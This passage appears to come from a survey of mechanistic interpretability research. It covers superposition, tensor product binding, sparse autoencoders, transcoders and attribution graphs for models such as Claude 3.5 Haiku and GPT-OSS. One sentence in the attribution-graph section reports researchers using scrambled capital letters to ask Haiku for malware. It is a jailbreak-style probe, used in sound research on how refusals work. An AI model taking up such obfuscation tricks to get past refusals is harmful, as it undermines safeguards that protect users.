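In 2025 Dan Braun (not the Braun who tested steering vectors) and colleagues seemed to have found a clear case of a network learning to compute in superposition. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 sparse features. It reached a lower loss than the obvious solution, which is to handle 50 features perfectly and ignore the rest. They concluded that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

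Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation, which Shi and colleagues describe. The network also had a residual connection, which adds its input to its output, and a fixed random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. Together these made the task equivalent to computing

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a matrix that mixes the features a little. The network could therefore lower its loss by fitting the linear part, Mx. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network that had first trained with the mixing. They ran each setting only once and didn't fully explain the trained network, but their result removes the main evidence for the original claim.

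In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the residual connection and the mixing, and changed the loss. Under squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. When training penalised the fourth power of the error, the network learned all 100 features about equally well.

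The exponent matters because it determines whether a few large errors are worse than many moderate ones. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or make an error of 0.8 on both. The total squared error is 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, but with fourth powers the totals are 1 and 0.82. So squared error favours dropping a feature, whereas the fourth power favours sharing.

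In the new network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation pattern to the neurons that served another. In every pair they tested, the largest output switched to the other feature. This result is much better evidence than a low loss because it tests the proposed mechanism directly. The outputs were somewhat too small, with about 81 percent of the correct slope.

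The dispute has therefore ended with a trained network that probably computes in superposition, though it is a different network from the one that started the dispute. Networks don't always need a special loss for this, since Elhage and colleagues saw sharing under squared error in the absolute-value task. Language models train on yet another loss and a much more varied task, so we can't infer from these experiments how much computation language models do in superposition.

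### A logic gate without a neuron

In McCulloch and Pitts's networks, a single neuron can compute an AND. In the construction with 1,000 features, no single neuron computes A AND B. Each neuron detects whether at least two of the roughly 100 features in its subset are active, so it contributes to almost 5,000 different ANDs. Removing one neuron makes all of those ANDs slightly less accurate but doesn't eliminate any of them.

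The gate still exists as a relation between inputs and a direction in the layer's activation. The activation along that direction is close to 1 when A and B are both active, and close to 0 otherwise. A later layer can use this value as it would the output of a single neuron. Unlike an ordinary gate, which works for all inputs, this one fails when too many features are active.

A network can also contain a gate of this type without ever using it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains a direction for the AND of every pair of features. The direction for "A and B" gives each neuron a positive weight if its connections to A and B have the same sign, and a negative weight if they have opposite signs. A linear probe for "A and B" can therefore succeed on a layer that has learned nothing about A or B, even if nothing in the network uses that direction.

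To show that a network uses a particular gate, researchers therefore have to intervene on the pattern across the whole group of neurons, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did. Changing one neuron disturbs thousands of gates slightly without isolating any of them.

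## How can a vector represent which property belongs to which object?

A direction for "red AND circle" runs into the binding problem, as Thorpe's semi-local code did: its reading is the same for a red circle next to a blue square as for a blue circle next to a red square. If a network represents each scene as a plain sum of feature vectors, no later layer can distinguish the scenes either, because

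red + circle + blue + square = blue + circle + red + square.

The two sums are equal whatever the four vectors are, so more dimensions or less interference wouldn't help. The problem comes up wherever order or grouping matters. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, and 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 contain the same symbols.

### Multiplying before adding

In 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object. For the coloured shapes, we can treat each shape as a role and its colour as the filler.

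Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let circle be (1, 0) and square (0, 1). The tensor product of a filler f and a role r is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢ·rⱼ. We take this product for each object and add the results:

```
red circle  + blue square:   | 1 0 |  +  | 0 0 |  =  | 1 0 |
                             | 0 0 |     | 0 1 |     | 0 1 |

blue circle + red square:    | 0 0 |  +  | 0 1 |  =  | 0 1 |
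                             | 1 0 |     | 0 0 |     | 1 0 |
```

The first scene is now the identity matrix, and the second is the same matrix with its columns swapped. To find the colour of the circle, we multiply the matrix by the vector for "circle", an operation called unbinding. This picks out the first column, which is (1, 0), or red, for the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

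With these simple vectors, each coloured shape has its own entry in the matrix, so we have only rebuilt Thorpe's local code. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point, that roles of this kind reduce the tensor product to a set of separate slots. But roles can also overlap. If square is (0.6, 0.8), the first scene becomes a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by "circle" gives (1, 0.6), which is red mixed with a lot of blue. Multiplying it by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly (1, 0), which is red, because that vector's dot product is 1 with circle and 0 with square. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

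The choice of roles also matters. If we bind both colour and size to shape, a large red circle with a small blue circle gives the same result as a small red circle with a large blue one. One remedy is to multiply together the vectors for colour, size and shape. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) builds roles out of other roles in this way, which produces a three-dimensional array instead of a matrix.

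### The price in dimensions

Binding two vectors of length n produces n² numbers. When n is 1,000, that is a million numbers for two vectors and a billion for three. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024), a survey of proposed binding mechanisms, describes much of the later research as a bag of tricks for avoiding this growth.

The best-known trick is Tony Plate's holographic reduced representation, which needs only n numbers. It combines filler and role by circular convolution:

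cₖ = Σⱼ fⱼ · rₖ₋ⱼ,

where the indices run from 0 to n − 1 and wrap around. This adds up the entries of the tensor product along diagonals that also wrap around at the edges. In our example, the first scene becomes (2, 0) and the second (0, 2), so they are still different. But a red circle and a blue square on their own are both (1, 0), which means that (2, 0) could equally be two red circles.

Long random vectors make such clashes unlikely. Unbinding returns a noisy copy of the filler, which we have to compare with a list of known fillers to find the closest match. The noise grows as we add more pairs. Holographic representations therefore use fewer dimensions but introduce interference, much as superposition does.

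*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compared these operations as descriptions of a small network trained to reverse sequences. With 20-dimensional fillers and roles, the tensor product worked well, but circular convolution and elementwise multiplication did not. With 60 dimensions, elementwise multiplication did about as well as the tensor product, and circular convolution worked with one of the two sets of roles that suited the task. These two operations then produce 60 numbers, far fewer than the 400 in the tensor product's 20-by-20 matrix, so a network may be able to bind well enough without a full tensor product.

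### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Smolensky's proposal became part of an argument about whether networks could be models of thought. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this because both sentences have the same constituents and the same rules apply to them. But a network that uses an unrelated pattern for each sentence could learn one without the other.

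Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks without constituent structure aren't viable models of the mind. They thought a network with this structure would merely be implementing a symbolic system. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common replies. Some critics built specialised networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed possible, and others argued that the pair had overstated how systematic people are.

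Smolensky's construction is a reply of the first kind. "Cats" has the same filler vector whether it is subject or object, so the two sentences are related by design. But every number in the final vector can depend on every word, so the constituents don't have separate places as words on a page do. A sceptic could therefore object that the constituents exist only in our description, and that only the whole vector affects what the network does.

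If unbinding is exact, the matrix stores the same information as a symbolic structure, so it looks like an implementation of symbols. It becomes an alternative to them when it does something ordinary symbols can't, such as letting a role hold a blend of 0.7 red and 0.3 blue. Smolensky's view, called limitivism, is that networks approach symbolic systems in some limit but only approximate them in practice.

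Part of the disagreement is about what should count as "symbolic". *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) distinguishes the claim that thought uses language-like representations from Fodor's stronger claim that the brain also processes them digitally. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out the stronger claim but not the weaker one. Tensor products would fit the weaker claim, since they have constituents but store them as continuous numbers.

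### Do trained networks contain tensor products?

In 1990, Smolensky thought the learning methods of the time were too weak for networks to learn the structure of language. He expected that if networks ever learned it, explaining how would require an analysis like his. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, carried out such an analysis in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026).

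They first choose a set of roles and train a separate model to imitate a network's activation E with the formula

E ≈ W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Training sets the filler vectors fᵢ, the role vectors rᵢ, the matrix W and the constant vector b. W converts the tensor product into a vector with the same number of dimensions as E. McCoy and colleagues then replace E with the imitation and check whether the network's output is still correct.

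For a small recurrent network that reversed lists of letters, they gave each letter a role based on its position from both ends of the list. The network's answers were right at least 99.98 percent of the time in each of ten training runs. A version that gave every letter the same role did poorly, as expected, because it is just a plain sum. The plain sum worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The number of adjustable values alone doesn't explain the good fits, since the 729 roles based on a letter's neighbours fitted worse than the 21 based on position.

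McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input with imitations, except for text that was the same in every prompt. They got the best imitation by assuming that each token's vector contains that token and all the earlier ones, with roles such as "adjective describing the object". On all six tasks, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

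The formula also let them edit one constituent at a time. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the subject. The model should then behave as if the economists were polite. Moving an adjective this way worked 98 percent of the time when the task was to change the sentence's tense, and 31 types of edit worked 90.3 percent of the time on average. This is good evidence against the sceptic's objection, because changing a single constituent had the effect the theory predicts.

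The edits usually changed the vectors of many tokens. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vector of the token in question, swapping one word for another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much worse. The model apparently stores a word's identity mostly at that word's position and spreads information about structure over several positions.

### Products or a long list?

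A network could achieve the same result without binding by having an unrelated vector for each combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 50,000 words and 20 roles, it would need a million vectors. A tensor product needs only 50,020, one for each word and one for each role.

To find out which is the case, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs of fillers and roles while training their imitation. If the network's vectors for different pairs were unrelated, the imitation could only guess the missing ones. With three pairs missing, it would put the three leftover words into the three empty positions at random and be right one time in six. It did better than guessing for all the networks except a small transformer trained to interleave letters from the two ends of a list, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

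However, the networks had seen the withheld pairs during their own training, so the result doesn't show that they can handle a word in a new role, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about. In 2020, Kim and Linzen found that networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations they have seen.

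The imitations also leave out much of what is in a language model's activations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that tensor products explained about 94 percent of the variance in small recurrent networks. For activations at the full stop ending a sentence in three language models, they report only that the figure was above 60 percent. Some of the remainder may be noise, but some may be information that the chosen roles don't cover.

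Zhang and McCoy also show that tensor products are compatible with much of the evidence for linear directions. Consider the analogy

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩,

where each bracket is the vector for a sequence. Under the formula, everything in the last two vectors on the left cancels except the change from 1 to 5 in second place, so the analogy holds for the same reason as "king" and "queen". Similarly, unbinding is a linear operation, so it can serve as a linear probe for the filler of a given role. Each pair still contributes one vector to a sum, and the tensor product adds a rule for how the vectors of different pairs are related.

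McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products. But for a fixed role, the formula multiplies the filler by a fixed matrix, and an attention head does something similar when it copies information from one position to another. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss this type of binding separately, as r = Ax + By, where the matrices A and B mark whether a vector belongs to the first or second item of a pair. They say the match with attention isn't exact, partly because a single head's matrix preserves only some of the dimensions. They also mention a 2022 study that looked for binding of this general kind in CLIP, with largely negative results.

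### Binding with tags

A transformer doesn't always have to pack a whole scene into one vector, because it has a vector for each token. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt found signs that language models use these vectors to bind properties to objects with tags, which they called binding IDs. In Wattenberg and Viégas's summary, part of the residual stream holds a tag, and two tokens belong together if their tags are similar. In a description of our first scene, "red" and "circle" would share one tag, while "blue" and "square" would share another. To answer a question about the circle, an attention head could attend to the colour with the matching tag.

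This method depends on keeping the tokens separate. If we add up the four tagged vectors, each tag appears twice however the colours and shapes are paired, so both scenes again give the same sum.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes an intervention that tests whether a model uses tags. Each prompt lists two entities and an attribute for each, then asks about one of the entities. The researchers average the vectors at the question's position over many prompts that ask about the first entity, and separately over many that ask about the second. They then subtract the first average from a new prompt's vector and add the second. If the model answers by matching tags, it should give the other entity's attribute. They compute the averages on half of the entities and test on the rest, so success can't depend on particular names.

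Tags based on position don't seem to be enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks and found that retrieval by position works well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on two other mechanisms. Suppose a text describes a red circle and we ask which shape is red. A lexical mechanism retrieves the shape that came with the word "red", while a reflexive one uses a direct pointer to the word "circle".

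### Duplicate and hidden features

Binding could cause problems for methods that treat an activation as an unordered bag of features, as sparse autoencoders do. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. If x holds the current token's features and y the previous token's, the result is x + Ay, where A is a matrix. If the model has 1,000 features, a sparse autoencoder is likely to find 2,000 directions, because each feature v also appears as Av, which they call an echo feature. The autoencoder's list of directions wouldn't show that v and Av represent the same property in different roles.

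Products would be harder to deal with because there could be so many of them. If 1,000 features can each combine with 1,000 others, there are a million possible pairs, each with its own direction. Many pairs would be too rare for an autoencoder to find, even if their parts were common. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". In a 2023 catalogue of features from a small language model, they found one feature for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. We would expect this if the model combined features by multiplication, but it could also have separate features because treating the two kinds of text differently is useful.

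Tags might not appear in such a catalogue at all. Different tags in the same text only need to be far apart, so a given tag may not have a consistent meaning across texts.

Echo features could also partly explain why the best directions for probing and steering differ. Suppose v represents toxic content, and we train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". The probe may learn Av, the direction for toxicity in the previous token, which would predict toxic text well. But subtracting Av would do little to make the text less toxic if the next word depends mainly on v.

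Wattenberg and Viégas acknowledge that all of this is conjecture based on idealised models. McCoy and colleagues' results make the concern more pressing, since GPT-OSS's vectors seem to contain many bound pairs at once. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence for echo features and would also help organise the catalogue.

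### Approximate symbols

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as support for limitivism, because their edits usually worked but sometimes failed. The failures are weak evidence, because a network that uses exact symbols could still respond wrongly to some edits if the imitation had slightly wrong vectors or an unsuitable set of roles.

Their other main argument uses a decoder trained to reconstruct a complex sentence from the vector for its final full stop. The decoder reproduced 71 percent of sentences perfectly from the actual vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96 percent from the tensor product imitations, which it had never trained on. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors are a noisy version of a symbolic structure. The result does suggest that the decoder relies on the tensor product format. But each imitation is built from the sentence itself, so it also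 supplies any words that the real vector has lost.

Griffiths and colleagues, who include McCoy, see a role for symbols in describing the problem that a system solves, rather than the procedure it uses to solve it. David Marr called these the computational level and the algorithmic level. Grammar, logic and programming languages describe the problem well, since language models train on text and code that follow their rules. But a network can approximate these systems without using their rules internally. Because language models now produce much of the systematic behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn took as evidence for symbols, the same behaviour in people is no longer good evidence that human minds work by manipulating symbols. Griffiths and colleagues say that new evidence about the algorithmic level could come from understanding how networks produce the behaviour. The work on tensor products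 tries to provide this kind of evidence.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that language models use both symbolic and distributed processing because language itself is partly regular and partly fuzzy. For example, verbs take a past tense and prepositions don't, but the choice between "fast" and "swift" follows no rule. She counts processing as near-symbolic if a small part of the network is causally involved in a single linguistic construct. In a translation model studied in 2019, for instance, changing one neuron switched the translation of "the interested parties" from the feminine *las partes interesadas* to the masculine *los partidos interesados*, which refers to political parties.

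Boleda admits that her definition is fuzzy, and a reviewer objected that nobody has shown such localised mechanisms to act as symbolic components in a larger system. Her criterion also differs from Smolensky's. A neuron for grammatical gender is local but may not be able to combine with different roles. The constituents of a tensor product can move between roles, but moving one may change every number in the vector.

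## How are features and circuits extracted from a trained model?

A neuron for grammatical gender, or a vector for "cats as subject", represents something at one point in a network's computation. A circuit also includes the earlier features that activate a feature, the later features it affects, and the weights that connect them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Methods for finding circuits differ mainly in how they split the network.

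### Two early circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) examines how the car detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier, uses its inputs from the window, wheel and car-body neurons. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, and the weights depend on where in the patch each part appears. Windows near the top excite the car neuron and windows near the bottom inhibit it, while wheels do the reverse. If we simplify these weights to 1 and −1, windows above wheels give a total of 2, and the same parts upside down give −2. The weights show how the network combines its features, which we couldn't learn from a list of them.

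This circuit is easy to read because each part has its own neuron. One layer later, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Induction heads, the copying heads that researchers at Anthropic described in 2021, form a circuit from attention alone. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". A shorter version is "Aunt Sally waved. Aunt".

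The circuit needs two attention steps. First, a head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "Sally" now also records that the previous token was "Aunt". Then the induction head, in a later layer, uses the current token as its query and compares it with these records:

| Position | Token | Record of the previous token | Match with "Aunt" |
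|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | no |
| 2 | Sally | Aunt | yes |
| 3 | waved | Sally | no |
| 4 | . | waved | no |
| 5 | Aunt | . | no |

If a match scores 5 and a mismatch scores 0, the softmax puts e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97 percent, of the attention on "Sally". The head copies that token, which makes "Sally" the likely next word.

A single attention layer couldn't do this, because the vector at "Sally" initially contains nothing about "Aunt". For the two heads to work together, the later head's key weights must read the directions along which the earlier head writes. Researchers call a head's query and key weights its QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and its value and output weights its OV circuit, which determines what it copies.

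Most neurons in larger models don't have such clear roles, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads are often polysemantic too. Researchers therefore tend to look for features first, then for the connections between them.

### Learning a list of directions

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a large collection of a model's activations, while the model's weights stay fixed. For each activation h, it computes the strengths f of n features and reconstructs h from them. Usually n is much larger than the number of dimensions h has.

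f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, these columns have length 1, and training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

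The penalty affects which directions the autoencoder learns. Suppose it has one feature along each axis of a plane and the activation is (3, 3). Using both features at strength 3 reconstructs the activation exactly, with a total strength of 6. A single feature along the diagonal could also reconstruct it exactly, with a strength of 4.24. So if "red" and "square" often occur together, the penalty favors giving red squares their own direction. Researchers therefore dispute whether the learned directions are the ones the model uses.

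The penalty also makes readings too low. For one feature whose true strength is 3, the loss (3 − f)² + λf is smallest at f = 3 − λ/2. Newer versions reduce this problem with other penalties and activation functions. For example, JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, while TopK keeps only the k strongest features.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain what other evidence a label needs, using a Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. A feature for famous landmarks would also be active for these inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge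 activated it strongly. They also amplified the feature, and the model began to mention the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

### Why transcoders make connections easier to read

Suppose we train one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP and another on its output. The effect of an input feature on an output feature depends on what else is active, because it passes through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. For example, raising a from 0 to 1 changes the output of the AND neuron ReLU(a + c − 1) only when c is 1, so no single number describes the effect of a.

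Marks and colleagues dealt with this by estimating each feature's effect with a linear approximation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) say in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that explaining a model's behaviour this way took thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Shi and colleagues point out that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model.

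A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation, a transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output:

MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is the direction it writes. Each feature also has a direction e along which it reads the residual stream. Apart from normalisation, the direct connection from feature s to a feature t in a later layer is therefore the dot product d_s · e_t, which is the same for every input. If it is 0.3 and s has a strength of 2, then s adds 0.6 to the input of t. Whether t becomes active still depends on its other inputs.

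The approximation has a drawback, and the evidence that transcoders are the better choice is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite results on six layers of Gemma 2 2B in which transcoders did worse than sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's output.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues used transcoders to trace how a model produces its next token for a particular prompt. They call the result an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, and its edges measure how much each node directly contributes to another.

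The first step was to train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues only used prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. The replacement is far from a full copy, partly because errors in early layers affect later ones.

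They therefore corrected the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they added an error node containing whatever the transcoder had missed. They also held the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The error nodes guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, even if the transcoder is useless, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

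With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, plus any constant terms. The edge from s to t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the strength of s. The weight w(s → t) adds up all the direct paths through the residual stream and the attention heads.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply the shares along each path to the output. Suppose the output gets 75 percent of its input from one feature, and that feature gets half of its input from a token. The token's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. Removing the least influential nodes and edges typically made graphs ten times smaller and lowered the share of behaviour explained by about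 20 percent.

The same calculation measures how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence that goes all the way back to tokens, here 0.375. The completeness score gives partial credit by taking the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, and averaging these shares with more weight on influential nodes. In the example it is

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.64.

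On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when each layer had a separate transcoder.

Cross-layer features also shorten the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it shows the wrong mechanism if the original model amplifies the signal layer by layer.

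Finally, researchers group similar features by hand into supernodes and test the graph by intervening on the original model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives the calculation for this intervention with a per-layer transcoder. If z holds the original feature strengths and z′ the changed ones, researchers add W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's actual output, which preserves everything the transcoder did not capture.

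### From Dallas to Austin

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by having memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both routes in the attribution graph:

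```
Dallas   →  Texas          →  say Austin
capital  →  say a capital  →  say Austin
Dallas   →  say Austin        (shortcut)
```

Each name stands for a group of features. For example, the features in "Say Austin" make the model more likely to output "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

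They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The model must have some way to get from a state to its capital that works for at least these two states. This is good evidence for the mechanism claim about the intermediate step, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Replacing Texas with places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

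Tests of the output matter more than tests of other features. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. The rest of the original model computes the output, which could therefore have differed from the graph's prediction.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples success cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

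Sometimes error nodes hide nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled capital letters to ask Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive feature can determine the answer. In Haiku, features for familiar people suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone, we may need to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant features by comparing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

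Another problem is that the features are often narrower than their labels suggest. Twelve prompts that all led Haiku to output "during" had no active feature in common. Grouping features by hand compensates for this on a single prompt but makes circuits on different prompts harder to compare.

Even when a graph looks complete, its predictions about interventions are only partly right. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Interventions changed the corrected replacement and the original model in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers.

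### Explaining attention

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs show what information moves between positions but not why. For "Aunt Sally", Haiku's graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally". It doesn't show that the head attended to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is how induction heads work. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

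Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added this information to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, apart from normalisation. So if we write the residual stream vectors at two positions as sums of features, the attention score between them becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the induction example, the important pair would be "current token is Aunt" and "previous token was Aunt".

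Attention is hard to explain partly because there are so many pairs of features. If a hundred features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every head. Gao and colleagues credit Kamath and colleagues with progress, but say that the resulting attention circuits usually aren't simple, because models spread the computation over several heads.

Circuits may be easier to extract if the model is changed first. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections. Accounting for 90 percent of an average edge in the attribution graph then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. But the further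 training may also have changed the model's mechanisms, so the results may not describe how the ordinary model works.

### What later work found

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, and other researchers have since adapted the method. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from a linear probe's score instead of an output token to show which features make a concept detectable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that takes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) made graphs of image generators and found that influence moved from the text to the image as generation went on.

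One of the best-known findings has been hard to reproduce in small models. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Changing these features affected the second line's last word, but only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They took this as evidence that the model plans its rhymes, although they found such features in only about half of the poems they studied.

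*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Interventions had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 cases, and in all 247 they again worked at only one position. But this position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyming word, and Jacopin found no sign of planned rhymes at the line break. So an intervention that works at only one position isn't enough to show planning. The result doesn't refute the finding about Haiku, a more capable model, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that planning develops as models get larger.

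Researchers are still changing the basic components. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four types of transcoder and finds that a cross-layer version with a fixed number of active features has the highest replacement and completeness scores. It scores only slightly higher than a per-layer version with the same number of active features, by 0.04 on replacement and 0.008 on completeness. A JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, and the paper attributes this high score to its larger number of active features (452 per token instead of 360). A transcoder can therefore get a higher replacement score by using more features, even when they describe the MLP less accurately.

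Transcoders may not be necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than a baseline that kept only strongly active neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that replacing a model's MLPs with transcoders changed its predictions more than replacing them with any of the paper's neuron-based versions, and that many transcoder features were "neurons in disguise". The results could differ because Ameisen and colleagues chose neurons with a simple threshold, which is a crude method. Together with the results of Arora and colleagues on sparse circuits of neurons, these findings make neurons a serious alternative again.

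Manual work remains a bottleneck, so *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features and sort them into groups. The method works on both neurons and transcoder features, which would make it easier to compare the two. So far it covers one model and a small set of tasks, and it does not account for where in the prompt each feature is active or how features influence one another.

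### Training a model to have small circuits

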